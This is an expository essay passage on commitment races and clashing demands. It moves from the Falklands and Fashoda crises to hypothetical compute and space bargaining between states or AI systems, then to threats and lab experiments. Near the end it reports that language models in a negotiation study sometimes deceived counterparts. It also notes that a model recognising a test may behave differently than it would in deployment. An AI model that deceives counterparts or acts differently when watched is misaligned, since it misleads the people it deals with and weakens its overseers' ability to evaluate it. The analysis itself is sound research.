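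Neither government had lost all its freedom to compromise, though. Britain had already conceded that Argentina might have some part in running the islands. The War Cabinet asked Haig to put his draft to Argentina first rather than rejecting it, and planned to take it to Parliament if the junta accepted. The junta turned it down on 29 April because it did not guarantee an eventual transfer of sovereignty. Gompert writes in *American Diplomacy Haig Mission* that at times during the mediation, people had thought Argentina might settle for less. Haig recounts in Time's *Alexander Haig* that General Galtieri, the head of the junta, urged him to seek a peaceful solution and then sent him to the full junta, where the talks reached another impasse.

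The strongest evidence against lock-in is that both sides changed their demands as the military situation changed. Until British troops were established on the islands, the junta was confident that it could drive them off. Freedman writes that it became more conciliatory once this began to look difficult, while Britain's position hardened as its prospects improved. A government that could no longer withdraw its demand would not have softened as its prospects worsened. The junta's confidence looks more like the mistaken optimism in Fearon's first explanation. It may have kept Argentina from a favorable settlement, since Freedman thinks a role in an interim administration could well have led to an agreement that met the junta's demands.

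Arquilla and Rasmussen give misjudgement less weight. In *The Origins of the South Atlantic War*, they argue that the long negotiations after the invasion did much to reduce the effect of any misperceptions. They trace the war's outbreak to the rapidly shrinking power gap between Britain and Argentina and to organisational factors. In a note for the research organisation RAND, Freedman writes that Britain did not appreciate the islands' symbolic importance to Argentina, and that only a small detachment of Royal Marines defended them.

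Argentina discovered how hard it would be to give the Falklands back only after it had taken them, so public demands help explain why the talks failed but not why the junta invaded.

Argentine forces surrendered in June without any agreement on future negotiations. American leaders had warned that only a negotiated settlement could last, but Argentina has not tried to retake the islands by force since.

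### Fashoda, 1898

The dispute over Fashoda, a small town on the White Nile in Sudan, began when France and Britain moved into the same land. Deseret News' *This week in history the French back down at Fashoda* (2015) traces it to the fact that, by 1894, the French believed Britain would not reassert control over Sudan. France sent Captain Marchand across Africa with a dozen French officers and 150 African soldiers. They reached Fashoda in July 1898, after travelling for more than two years. According to World History Encyclopedia's *Fashoda Incident*, General Kitchener, who led the Anglo-Egyptian army, won the Battle of Omdurman on 2 September and then received orders to go upriver and confront them.

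The French expedition was a poor way to bargain because it took so long to arrive that Britain had an army in Sudan by the time the two sides met. The crisis still ended peacefully, because France withdrew.

The political scientist Branislav Slantchev discusses the case in *Audience Costs Theory and Its Audiences*, a reply to a critique by the historian Marc Trachtenberg. Audience costs are the penalties leaders suffer at home when they back down. Trachtenberg had noted that the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, went public to show a belligerent population that he was not giving anything away, and that he could not then make even minor concessions. Much more was at stake for the British public than a town on the Nile, and the history website Not Even Past describes dignity as the main British concern.

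Slantchev and Trachtenberg agree that Britain's military moves, rather than its speeches or published diplomatic papers, made France give way at Fashoda. Salisbury may have been unable to retreat, which would fit Schelling's advice to tie one's own hands so that the other side yields, but that is not what persuaded the French.

The French parliament had voted 477 to 18 to fund the mission, but Trachtenberg and Slantchev disagree about whether France was reasonable to attempt it. Trachtenberg thinks Britain's position was clear from the start and that French policy was not essentially rational. Slantchev replies that France may have been gambling on Russian support and an international conference, where it might have won concessions elsewhere in Africa. When Russian support failed to appear and Britain prepared for war, France gave up the attempt.

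On Slantchev's reading, France made a risky demand at Fashoda in the hope that Britain would yield, and the demand clashed with Britain's. The two avoided war because France could still withdraw and learned in time how determined Britain was. France's position on the ground was also weak, so it might have backed down just as quickly if Salisbury had said nothing in public. Fashoda shows that a clash need not lead to war when one side can retreat, but it doesn't show how much Britain gained by being unable to retreat.

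In another crisis Slantchev mentions, public demands seem to have mattered more. For years, the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, negotiated secretly with China over their border. When the opposition forced him to publish the letters, the public outcry led his government to refuse the concessions China wanted and take a more aggressive line on the frontier. China concluded that Nehru had committed himself to conceding nothing, and attacked in 1962. Slantchev believes the two countries might have settled the dispute if the talks had stayed private. Even in this case, only India was clearly locked into its position. China seems to have chosen war because it saw no other way to change Indian policy.

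### Compute

*Compute* is the computing power used to train and run AI systems, mostly supplied by specialised chips in large data centres. In one respect it is easier to share than land, because rivals can count chips, trade them or take turns using them, and no chip has the symbolic value of a holy city. If two companies in the same country both want 60% of a factory's output, the loser can wait for the next batch, look for another supplier or go to court.

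The stakes rise if more compute now means more power later. A state with the most computing power might develop much better AI, use it to improve its weapons and industry, and then dictate terms to other states. Giving up some compute, like giving up the Finnish islands, could then weaken a state in every later negotiation. A state might refuse even a small concession for this reason alone, even if it had made no prior commitment.

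Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) illustrates how much rivals could gain from agreement. In its example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. Without a deal, each has an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so great that it could take almost everything. The winner would end up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. Forethought assumes that each state values every tenfold increase in its resources equally. Each would therefore value the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, whereas an even split would give each 5,000.

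On these assumptions, the bargaining range runs from about 1% to 99% of the total. If both states bound themselves to demanding 60%, each would get a gamble worth 100 units instead of the certain 4,000 it could have had by yielding. A range this wide gives both sides a strong reason to yield, but it also encourages each to demand a lot, because each knows how much the other would lose by refusing.

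The result depends heavily on how much the two states dislike risk. If each valued every unit equally, the gamble would be worth 5,000.5 units to each of them, slightly more than an even split. Those values add up to more than 10,000, so no division would satisfy both. The costs of war or a wasteful race would reopen a bargaining range, but a much narrower one. Forethought also assumes that both states agree on the odds and expect one of them to win outright, which real governments may not.

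Suppose two states are negotiating a limit on their data centres. Each has publicly insisted on 60% of the permitted total, so they reach no agreement and keep building. The failed bargain leads first to a race, in which neither state has attacked the other and each still has its own chips. But a state that starts to fall behind may expect its rival to become too powerful to resist, and Powell's condition then applies. If disabling the rival's data centres would destroy only a tenth of what is at stake, an expected shift of 12 percentage points in the odds of winning could be enough to make a patient state attack.

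Historians would probably call such a war preventive, and they would be right. Incompatible demands would have contributed to it by blocking an agreement that might have kept the balance of power from shifting, but only if the states could have enforced that agreement. If neither could have trusted the other to respect the agreed limit, more modest demands would not have prevented the war.

Forethought lists conditions under which two powers could sustain a bargain as both grow. Each must be able to observe the other's resources and capabilities, both must care about the future, and neither must be able to win by a single breach. The last condition depends on whether technology favours attack or defence. Forethought suggests that both powers might at first benefit from keeping some means of disabling each other's capabilities, so that neither could easily break away. It compares this to the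 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences to keep both sides vulnerable. But for states that have failed to agree, the same weapons make a strike possible. Secrecy adds to the danger, because a rival may be able to see a data centre's size from above but not what is running inside it.

No state has yet gone through this sequence, so the argument rests on models and on comparisons with other kinds of military competition. It also treats each state as a single actor, although private companies own much of the hardware and have their own reasons to avoid a war.

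### Space

Torges suggests imagining his two players as AI systems bargaining over the resources of space. Forethought's examples of what they might divide include rights to a fraction of the Sun's energy and titles to stars. These resources are vast and uninhabited, which ought to make compromise easy. A party that cares mainly about survival or comfort would have little reason to fight over whether it gets 40% or 60% of the stars. The danger comes from parties that always want more, or that care more about principles such as fairness or priority than about the resources themselves.

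A division of space could last far longer than a border on Earth. The party that first settled a star system could use the system's energy and materials to build defences. If defence is much easier than attack over interstellar distances, nobody could later drive the settlers out, even if the balance of power changed elsewhere. Forethought also suggests that parties could design AI systems to enforce an agreement even against the interests of whoever built them. If these systems worked, they could keep the original terms in place long after the parties regretted them.

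In Pei's model, later rounds of bargaining can keep demands moderate. A one-time division removes those rounds and so encourages harder bargaining, because a party that accepts 40% has no later chance to gain more.

Strong defences would make a failed bargain less likely to end in war. If neither side could take a settled star system from the other, rivals who disagreed about their shares would do better to race for empty systems than to attack occupied ones. They might waste a great deal in the race, and they could still clash where they arrived at about the same time, as the British and French did at Fashoda. If attack were easier than defence, settlers could lose what they had claimed, and the stability of any division would depend on the balance of power.

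Distance would make clashes harder to prevent or undo. The nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light-years away, so a question and its answer would take over eight years. Two parties that far apart could each commit to a demand years before hearing of the other's commitment, much as Schelling's bargainers do when their letters cross in the post. Fleets sent to claim distant systems would also be hard to recall. If a fleet left at 90% of the speed of light and its owner radioed an order to return one year after departure, the order would not reach the fleet until it was nine light-years away.

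Only the distances and the speed limit on signals are well established in all this. Nobody knows whether interstellar settlement is feasible, how fast ships could travel, or whether settlers could defend a system against a determined attacker. It is also unclear who would be bargaining. If a single state or AI system had already gained control on Earth, it would have no rival to bargain with.

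## How clashing demands differ from threats

In the conflicts described so far, two parties demand more of the same resource than there is to share. A party that can bind itself may also threaten to hurt anyone who refuses its demands. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo lists both demands and threats as ways to profit from committing first, and gives a harmless example of a threat. During a board game, a friend told him, roughly, "I commit to making you lose if you do that move," but Kokotajlo did not comply.

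### What makes something a threat

Schelling distinguishes threats from warnings. A country that says it will fight if attacked may only be warning others of what it would want to do anyway. A threat is a commitment to harm another party unless it complies, even though carrying it out would hurt the threatener too. Schelling's examples include ramming a car that won't give way and calling a costly strike over a few cents in wages. The threatener doesn't want to do these things, either before or after the other side chooses, but may want to commit to them because a threat that works never has to be carried out.

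A buyer who cannot pay more than $16,000 will act the same way whatever the seller does, so the seller must adapt. A threatener must instead commit to two different responses, one to compliance and one to defiance. Suppose, in an example modeled on a game in Schelling's essay, that a town has one shop and a newcomer may open another. If the newcomer stays away, the old shop earns 3 and the newcomer earns 1. If they share the town, each earns 2. If they fight a price war, neither earns anything.

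If the old shop commits to its normal prices, the newcomer opens and the old shop earns 2. If it commits to rock-bottom prices whatever happens, the newcomer stays away, but the old shop earns only, say, 1. To earn 3, it has to commit to cutting its prices to rock bottom if the newcomer opens and keeping them normal otherwise.

Without a commitment, the newcomer would have no reason to believe the old shop's threat of a price war, because once the second shop is open, a price war only costs the old shop money. The Effective Altruism Foundation's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda on conflict between advanced AI systems, notes that for this reason, rational agents never carry out threats in the standard analysis of a single encounter.

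### Five differences

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling distinguishes between taking what you want and making someone give it to you. An army that occupies a valley may hurt the people who live there, but that harm is a by-product, since the army would be just as satisfied with an empty valley. A kidnapper needs a victim because the harm he can do is his only means of getting paid.

A threat works only if its target understands what the threatener wants, can provide it, and expects to avoid the harm by doing so. Schelling observes that threatening to damage another car won't work if nobody is driving it. Incompatible demands don't need such a target. The two AIs in the Center on Long-Term Risk agenda can each lock in a claim to 60% before either has told the other what it wants.

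Someone considering a threat can prevent the harm by not making the threat, which leaves him no worse off than before. A party claiming a share of a resource has no equally safe choice. Asking for 40% avoids a clash with a rival that has locked in 60%, but not with one that has locked in 65%. A party that doesn't know its rival's claim can be sure of avoiding a clash only by asking for nothing.

Failed threats and clashing demands also differ in what determines the damage. A threatener chooses the harm, and Schelling writes that the threatener needs to know what an adversary treasures and fears. No threat is too large to deter if the other side believes it, because a threatener who expects to succeed doesn't expect to have to carry it out. A failed threat can therefore lead to something close to the worst thing the threatener could do to that particular victim. In a war over a valley, the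 damage is whatever the fighting happens to cause. That damage can also be terrible, and a war that begins over how to divide a resource may become a contest of threats. Schelling describes the war in Algeria as mainly a test of which side would first find the pain unendurable.

Finally, parties with incompatible demands can each sincerely believe that their own demand is fair, like the two AIs with different rules of fairness. A kidnapper can hardly believe this, but some people who make threats can. *Extortion and trade negotiations* points out that people can use extortion to obtain fair treatment, and that many boycotts during the civil rights movement might be examples. Fairness is therefore the least reliable of the five differences.

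### Four cases

The table applies these differences to four cases, the last two of which are mixed.

| | Extortion with nothing to divide | Two settlers claim one valley | "60%, or I destroy it all" | A vow to punish greedy claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the harm for? | Making the victim comply | Nothing; it is a by-product | Making the rival accept 40% | Keeping claims down |
| Does it need a target who can comply? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
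| Whose restraint would prevent it? | The extortionist's | Either settler's, but only by accepting whatever the other leaves | The threatener's, though the claims may still clash | The punisher's, though greedy claims would then pay |
| What determines the damage? | What the victim dreads | What fighting destroys | The value of the resource | The terms of the vow |
| Can both sides think themselves fair? | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Yes |

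Schelling shows that extortion requires no shared resource. His two players, North and East, play two games. In the first, East wants North to choose differently but cannot make it do so. In the second, both want the same outcome. They have nothing to bargain over in either game alone. But if they play both at once, East can threaten to spoil the outcome they both want, hurting itself as well, unless North gives way in the first game.

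North can protect itself by keeping the games separate, for example by giving each to a different agent whose pay depends only on that game. It can also make itself hard to reach with threats, just as the racketeer in Schelling's example can't sell protection to a customer he never finds at home.

These defences don't help the settlers. They are fighting over a single valley, so there is no second issue to take off the agenda, and a settler who refuses to talk may still lose land. They can clash without either threatening the other, because each fences off 60% of the valley and their claims overlap.

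A demand backed by a promise to destroy the resource is part clashing demand and part threat. The claim may clash with a rival's even without the promise, but the destruction is meant to make the rival back down. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* includes a milder form of conflict in which each side destroys part of what the other takes. A commenter on it explained why some of this destruction has to be punitive. Suppose you destroy only what your rival takes beyond 49%. The rival then risks nothing by committing to 70%. It gets 70% if you turn out to be timid and 49% if you don't, and 49% is the most you would have let it keep anyway. To discourage the attempt, you have to leave the rival with less than 49%. If you regard 49% as its fair share, this punishes the rival rather than just denying it a gain, as destroying only the excess would.

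A vow to punish anyone who asks too much also has the form of a threat, because it is conditional and whoever makes it hopes never to carry it out. But it contains a demand, since someone who vows to punish every claim above half is insisting on at least half for themselves. Two parties can keep such vows peacefully if each claims only what the other will tolerate. If they disagree about what counts as "too much", each may punish the other, as the two AIs do in Kokotajlo's example.

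*Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* suggests that differing ideas of fairness give everyone a reason not to enforce their own too strictly. It predicts that a broad consensus will emerge as a kind of average of these ideas. Such a consensus is more plausible among many parties that deal with one another than between two AIs that set their standards in advance and meet only once.

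### The threat inside a demand

*Extortion and trade negotiations* notes that even in ordinary bargaining, each offer carries an implied threat to walk away. The essay reserves "extortion" for cases in which a victim who resists and suffers the threatened harm ends up worse off than if the threatener had done nothing.

Suppose two states each hold half of a resource, and war is worth 0.3 to each. If one says "60%, or we leave things as they are", the other can refuse and keep its half. If it says "60%, or I attack", the other must either give up a tenth of the resource or fight a war that leaves it with only 0.3 on average. The attack would also reduce the threatener's own payoff from 0.5 to 0.3. This second demand meets the essay's conditions for extortion, although it differs from the first only in what happens if the other state refuses.

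Any demand carries an implied threat if failing to agree would be harmful enough. If both states know that failed talks will end in war, a state that refuses to accept less than 60% of a shared resource is in effect telling the other to concede or face war.

A threat need not involve violence. In the comments on *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, a reader asked about Walmart pressing its suppliers for lower prices. The writer replied that a supplier with only one possible buyer has to sell or go out of business, so refusing to buy amounts to a threat of ruin. The writer also explained how refusing might cost Walmart money. Suppose Walmart spends $1 checking each supplier, and no supplier will sell for less than $10. If it rejects an offer of $10.50 from a supplier it has already checked, it loses at least 50 cents, because buying from the next one will cost at least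 $11, including the check. Walmart might accept this loss to gain a reputation that pushes other suppliers' prices down.

Whether someone ends up worse off also depends on the default, meaning what would have happened without the threat, and the parties may disagree about this. *Extortion and trade negotiations* gives the Cuban missile crisis as an example. The Americans saw the default as a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviets saw it as countries being able to station missiles on their allies' territory, as the United States was doing in Turkey. The two settlers may disagree in the same way if each regards the valley as his own and the other's fence as the first hostile act.

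### What refusing every threat achieves

A natural response to extortion is a policy of never giving in to threats. Suppose an extortionist demands 10 and would have to spend 5 to carry out the threatened harm. Committing to the threat gains it 10 if the victim yields and loses it 5 if the victim refuses, so committing is worthwhile only if the chance of yielding is above one in three. If the victim is known never to yield, committing would lose 5, so the extortionist does better to leave that victim alone.

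But the extortionist has to learn of the victim's policy of refusing in time. Schelling stresses that a victim should show obstinacy before the other side commits to the threat. If both commit at once, the victim refuses and the extortionist carries out the harm. Being able to commit can also make the victim more vulnerable. Suppose North and East first play the game they agree on. If North cannot commit, East's threat is useless, because East must decide whether to spoil that game before finding out what North will do in the other. If North can commit, East can demand a binding concession in advance.

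Refusing an extortionist can also be less effective when there are other potential victims. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* describes an extortionist with 20 targets. If one refuses, the extortionist may welcome the chance to make an example of it. At the prices above, spending 5 to punish one target could persuade the other 19 to pay 10 each, for a profit of 185. By contrast, when a single government faces many potential hostage-takers, giving in would encourage more of them, and a hostage-taker gains little by carrying out a threat after the government has refused, because there are no other governments to intimidate.

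Everyone can refuse pure extortion at the same time. If all potential victims are known to refuse, nobody gains by threatening them, and they all keep what they have. But two parties who each insist on at least 60% of the same resource cannot both get that much, and if they reject a proposed division, they still need another one.

Suppose A demands 60% of a shared resource and will fight if it doesn't get it. B also considers 60% its due, and has sworn never to give in to threats. B sees A's demand as a threat and refuses. But B would rather fight than accept 40%, so its refusal is also a demand, incompatible with A's, and A can see it as a threat too. If A has sworn the same oath, neither can concede, and both go to war believing they are resisting extortion.

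A party that adopts this policy must therefore decide what counts as a threat. When it shares a resource with others, it must decide how much they may ask for before it treats their demands as extortion. Two parties that decide this separately may reach incompatible answers, even though both strongly oppose threats.

### The case for treating them as one problem

The Effective Altruism Foundation agenda models threats and demands together, as a game of Chicken in which each player may commit to carrying out a threat unless the other meets its demands. The players avoid disaster if at most one of them commits. If both commit, both may carry out their threats.

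The incentives are indeed similar. In either case, committing pays if the chance that the other side will yield is greater than

loss / (gain + loss),

where the gain comes from the other side yielding and the loss from its refusal. For the extortionist above, the threshold is 5/15, or one in three. In the earlier example of two rivals who can each commit to 60%, with war worth nothing, a party that commits gains 0.1 if its rival waits. If the rival has also committed, the party loses the 0.4 it could have had by yielding, so the threshold is 0.4/0.5, or 80%.

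The agenda also compares carrying out a threat with rejecting an unfair offer in the ultimatum game. In both cases, a party accepts a loss to make the other side lose too. Schelling sees a similar parallel between a failed threat and a stalemate over incompatible demands, because in each the two sides want to undo a commitment but disagree about how.

Treating clashing demands and threats as one problem makes most sense when two powers have no peers besides each other. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* concludes that extortion and hard bargaining were essentially the same thing between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. They had no other comparable rivals to impress, no clear default, and no way of leaving the contest. Two dominant AI systems could be in a similar position.

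Clashing demands and threats call for different remedies. The victim of a threat can try to divert it towards something less valuable, which is the idea behind surrogate goals. But fighting over a valley will damage it even if neither side intends the damage. A shared rule for dividing land could settle a quarrel between two settlers over the valley, but it wouldn't stop a blackmailer who has no land to divide with the victim.

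## What people and AI systems do when they can bind themselves

Many of the models above assume that anyone who can bind themselves to a demand will try to get as much as possible. Economists have tested this by giving people real money to divide and a way to commit to their demands.

### Binding claims on 12 euros

Chlaß and Miettinen recruited 288 students in Jena, Germany, and had pairs of them divide 12 euros. One student, the proposer, suggested a split in whole euros, and the other, the responder, set the smallest amount they would accept. If the offer was below that minimum, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. A deal was therefore worth 10 euros more to the pair than no deal.

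Each student played one of three versions of the game:

- Nobody could commit. The proposer made an offer without knowing the responder's minimum.
- Only the responder could commit, by fixing a minimum that the proposer saw before making an offer.
- Both could commit. Each fixed a minimum for themselves at the same time, and both saw the two figures before the proposer made an offer.

Commitments cost nothing and were always binding. Responders could later ask for more than they had committed to, but never less. If two commitments added up to more than 12 euros, the bargain failed.

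Students kept the same role for 16 rounds and faced a new partner each time. After every round, each partner learned what the other had done. The median student received 11 euros.

If nobody could commit, a purely selfish proposer would take everything or nearly everything, since the responder gains nothing by refusing a tiny offer. A selfish responder who could commit would claim 10 euros, leaving the proposer 2 euros, the same as with no deal. When both can commit, any two claims that add up to 12 euros form an equilibrium, provided the proposer gets at least 2. But the proposer, as in Miettinen and Perea's model, does not need to commit and can simply offer the responder the amount claimed. A responder who expects this will again claim 10 euros.

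No responder committed to 10 euros in either version. When only responders could commit, about 80% of commitments by experienced responders were for 5 or 6 euros. When both sides could commit, almost all commitments eventually fell on 5 or 6, including those by proposers, who had no selfish reason to commit. Chlaß and Miettinen estimate the average responder's commitment at about 6.4 euros, but their method treats a claim of 6 as anywhere between 6 and 7, so the typical claim was close to half.

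| Estimates for the end of the session | Nobody could commit | Only the responder could | Both could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responder's average earnings | €3.60 | €5.90 | €6.00 |
| Proposer's average earnings | €5.90 | €5.70 | €6.10 |
| Chance of a deal, compared with no commitment | – | 21 points higher | 26 points higher |

By the end, nearly every pair reached a deal in the two versions with commitments, while about a quarter of bargains still failed when nobody could commit. Responders earned over 2 euros more when they could bind themselves, while proposers earned about the same. Most of the responders' gain was money that failed bargains would otherwise have destroyed. The earnings come from fitted trends, so a pair's total can slightly exceed 12 euros.

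The students needed practice to do this well. When both sides could commit, the chance of a deal rose by about 2 percentage points a round, or about 30 points over the session. If almost every pair agreed by the end, roughly three in ten must have failed to agree at the start. The trends in earnings suggest a similar figure, though this is only a rough inference. Two AIs in a commitment race may get just one round, with no chance to practice first.

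### Why so few people overreached

A dislike of unequal shares explains only part of this restraint. Proposers in the game without commitments had almost the same opportunity as responders who could commit, but they were much greedier. Experienced proposers demanded more than half about 80% of the time, and seven proposers asked for 10 euros or more a total of 39 times.

Chlaß and Miettinen think that reciprocity fits the results better. In the model they use, a player feels goodwill towards a partner who leaves open the chance of getting more than half, and spite towards one who rules out even an equal share. Suppose a spiteful proposer minds each euro that goes to the responder as much as losing two-thirds of a euro. If the responder has committed to 7 euros, the proposer can accept the remaining 5, but the responder's 7 feels like a loss of about 4.70, so the deal is worth only about 30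 cents to the proposer. Without a deal, the proposer gets 2 euros, and so refuses, giving up 3 euros to deprive the responder of 7. A commitment to 6 causes no such resentment, and the proposer accepts it.

Even a selfish responder would be wise to ask such a partner for half. A commitment to 9 euros leaves the proposer 3, just 1 more than no deal, so the proposer gives up only 1 euro by refusing to punish greed. If a claim of 6 is sure to succeed, a claim of 9 earns more on average only if more than two-thirds of proposers accept it. These students may therefore have held back as much out of prudence as out of kindness.

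Chlaß and Miettinen also suggest that people care about having similar freedom to influence the result. Without commitments, the proposer chooses among a dozen splits and the responder can only accept or reject the offer. A moderate commitment narrows this gap, which may make both sides more willing to accept the outcome. After the game, the students took a test of moral reasoning, and Chlaß and Miettinen read the results as evidence that ideas about equal rights influenced how the students bargained.

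When only responders could commit, some kept demanding more than half, and proposers partly learned to give in. When proposers could commit too, these high demands became rarer as the session went on. Many proposers had bound themselves to half, so a responder who claimed 7 would usually get nothing. The proposers' power to commit seems to have made responders more moderate, but only after several rounds of failed bargains.

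### How far the result counts against the pessimistic models

In the 2008 model by Ellingsen and Miettinen, players who commit claim the whole pie. The responders in Jena could have claimed nearly all of it through a commitment that was free and certain to hold, but they did not. They never met the same partner twice, so a wish to build a reputation with their partners can't explain this. Any model that derives demands from bargaining power alone will probably predict larger demands than most people make.

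But the experiment did not recreate the conditions under which that model predicts conflict. Players in the model clash because committing costs a little or sometimes fails, whereas commitments in Jena were free and always held. Under the Jena conditions, the theory that assumes selfish players predicted a very unequal deal and no conflict. The results therefore cast doubt on the assumption that people claim as much as they can, but they don't show what people would do if commitments were costly or unreliable.

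Twelve euros also have an obvious middle, 6 each, but neither of the formal fairness rules discussed earlier selects it. The proposer has 2 euros to fall back on, so both Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would give the proposer 7 euros and the responder 5. If a proposer claimed 7 on this principle and a responder claimed 6 because half seemed fair, they would lose 10 euros between them because they disagreed over 1. The students learned to avoid this by treating half of the total as the fair share.

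Rivals dividing territory or computing power may not find such an obvious middle. They may disagree about what belongs in the total, whether existing holdings count, or how much weight to give different needs. Students at the same university are also likely to have similar ideas about fairness, whereas the agents that Stastny and colleagues trained separately sometimes developed incompatible ones.

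The effect of the small stakes is harder to judge. A student whose bargain failed lost a few euros, while a party to a war could lose everything it has. The experiment doesn't show whether people facing larger losses would make more moderate claims or be tempted to count on the other side yielding.

### Half-hearted commitments

In real negotiations, people can often choose how firmly to bind themselves. In *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility*, Chen, Wang and Zong (2023) gave responders this choice in a modified ultimatum game. Before receiving an offer, each responder announced the smallest amount they would accept and chose a penalty to pay if they accepted less.

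A commitment was fully credible if the penalty was so high that the responder would lose money by accepting any offer below the minimum. Fewer than 40% of the responders chose a penalty that high. Most of the others passed up an advantage, because proposers were more likely to give in and offer more when the commitment was firm. Women and people who disliked inequality were more likely to commit only partially.

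Responders might have kept the penalty low to leave room for a deal with a demanding proposer. Chen and colleagues checked this by telling some responders the smallest share their proposer would accept. According to Chlaß and Miettinen's summary of the experiment, responders' commitments did not change with what they knew about the proposer's commitment, which suggests that this was probably not the reason.

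These findings have mixed implications for the argument about commitment races. Kokotajlo suggests that people often escape disaster because they find it hard to bind themselves. Most of Chen and colleagues' responders could have bound themselves fully but chose not to, which suggests that people are also reluctant to do it. But the argument also assumes that parties adjust to commitments they learn of, and the responders did not do this when they made their own. If rivals behave the same way, faster communication may prevent fewer clashes than hoped.

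### Sending someone else to bargain

Schelling's buyer could also commit himself by sending an agent with fixed instructions. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic delegation*, found that proposers in an ultimatum game got a larger share when they used a delegate, whether they chose to or had to. The delegates in this game could not serve as a commitment device, so people may gain from sending an agent for reasons other than commitment.

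Responders did worse when they used a delegate and the proposer could not observe this. Proposers thought a delegate would be more willing to accept a tough offer, so the responder's share fell. Chlaß and Miettinen note that a delegate did benefit either side when the other could see the delegate's incentives. This agrees with Schelling's point that a commitment helps only if the other side knows about it. An AI that builds a tough successor may likewise gain nothing from the successor's toughness if its rival expects the successor to be soft.

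The two sides in this experiment did not commit at the same moment, so their commitments could not cross like Schelling's letters. The experiment therefore shows how people benefit from delegates, but not how often two sides with binding instructions would clash.

### Copying a stubborn rival

Someone who cannot make a binding commitment may still gain by pretending to have made one. The economists Abreu and Gul modelled this by supposing that a few stubborn bargainers demand a fixed share and never accept less, and that nobody can tell who they are. A flexible bargainer can copy their demand and hope the other side gives in. If both sides do this, each waits for the other to yield while the delay makes the prize less valuable.

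Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer (2015) tested this in a laboratory in *Bargaining and Reputation*. Players first made simultaneous claims, as in the Nash demand game. If the claims were incompatible, each player repeatedly chose whether to insist or give in. When the experimenters introduced stubborn types, participants imitated them, broadly as the theory predicts.

Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022), in *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, let players change their claims during the game. Players took turns proposing how to divide a pie that shrank by 10% after every round. Some games had no robots, while in the rest players knew they might face a robot that always demanded 70%. The experimenters also varied whether a player could walk away, which would give each side a third of the pie.

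Without stubborn robots, two selfish bargainers should agree at once, and the player who makes the first offer should get about 53%, because the pie would shrink before the other player could make the next offer. The possibility of meeting a robot changes this. If you face a demand for 70% and your rival is a robot, holding out only shrinks the 30% you will end up with. If your rival is a person pretending to be a robot, holding out for a round may get you about 47% of the original pie. Assuming a pretender would give in at once, holding out is worthwhile unless you think the chance of facing a robot is above about 85%. So pretending helps only if it is convincing, and in the meantime it delays agreement.

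The option to walk away should stop this. Nobody has a reason to accept a robot's offer of 30% if they can get 33% by leaving. A person therefore gains nothing by copying the robot's demand, and two flexible players should again agree at once.

This option greatly reduced copying and delay in the games with robots. Without robots, it shortened delays but did not reduce copying. Heggedal and colleagues conclude that the option deters bluffing only when the players share a belief about what a stubborn demand looks like. In their experiment, the players shared this belief because the experimenters had told them about the robots. Two AIs meeting for the first time would have no such announcement.

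However, the option to walk away did not make players better off overall, because they used it too often. A player who leaves gets only a third of the pie, and at least a third goes to waste. Someone who walks away from an offer of 40% therefore gives up about 7% of the pie to deny the rival 27%. Heggedal and colleagues attribute such choices to a sense of fairness. They point out that mere stubbornness about getting half cannot be the reason, because leaving also yields less than half.

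Players made fewer aggressive demands in later games, but such demands remained common. In another version, the experimenters revealed after each game whether the opponent had been a robot or a person, so that people who had posed as robots would be found out. This made little difference to how often people posed as robots.

Walking away is the closest thing to war in these experiments, since either side can do it without the other's consent and both may lose by it. Some people walked away when accepting would have paid them more. A sense of fairness may have kept the students in Jena from asking for too much, but here it also led people to destroy value when others did. Walking away is milder than war, though, because it still gave both players a third of the pie.

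Only the robots had a demand they couldn't change. The people in the experiments by Embrey and colleagues and by Heggedal and colleagues could give in later, so they were stubborn but not locked in. Experiments by Chlaß and Miettinen and by Chen and colleagues did let people bind themselves, but mostly found moderate or partial commitments. People may be more willing to pretend they can't back down than to give up the ability to do so.

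Heggedal and colleagues also mention other bargaining experiments, in which self-serving biases caused deadlock and delay. Those experiments are closer to the case of two AIs with different fairness rules, which could clash even if neither bluffed.

### Language models

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares how people and four large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, make concessions in negotiations. Some of the negotiations used ordinary language and others only numerical offers. The researchers also varied how much the negotiators knew about the market and tested six situations in which one side had more power than the other.

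They described each negotiator's sequence of offers with an S-shaped curve, the hyperbolic tangent, which can represent someone who barely moves at first, then concedes quickly, then stops. They compared the negotiators using a measure of the timing of concessions, which they call burstiness, and a measure of how rigid the offers are, the Concession-Rigidity Index.

People adapted smoothly to the situation and worked out what the other side wanted. The models tended to anchor their offers at an extreme of the range where a deal was possible, and to aim for a fixed point regardless of their bargaining power or the context. They used few strategies and sometimes deceived the other side. More advanced models did not negotiate better.

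Suppose a seller would accept $100 for something that a buyer values at $150. A seller anchored at the extreme would ask for about $150, and a buyer anchored there would offer about $100. Each would claim the whole gain from the trade, as players do in the most pessimistic models of commitment. In this respect, the language models are more like those players than the students in Jena are.

But a model that makes an extreme offer can still back down. The stubbornness that Shah and colleagues observed is a reason to worry about what such models would ask for, but it is little evidence of whether they would race to bind themselves if they could. Their finding that better models were no better at bargaining applies to the models they compared, and later ones may behave differently.

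The models' failure to work out the other side's position may be the more important result. In the 12-euro game, the students learned which claims would be compatible by seeing what other people did. An AI that aims for the same point regardless of its rival would learn less this way. If it also had to make a binding demand before bargaining began, it could not correct a poor guess.

A direct test of Kokotajlo's argument would let two models bind themselves to demands at the same time, without seeing each other's choice, and make both lose if their demands clashed. The experimenters would also have to convince the models that the demands were binding and the losses real. A model that recognises a test, or treats the exercise as fiction, may make a commitment it would avoid if real resources were at stake, or show restraint that it would not show outside the laboratory.

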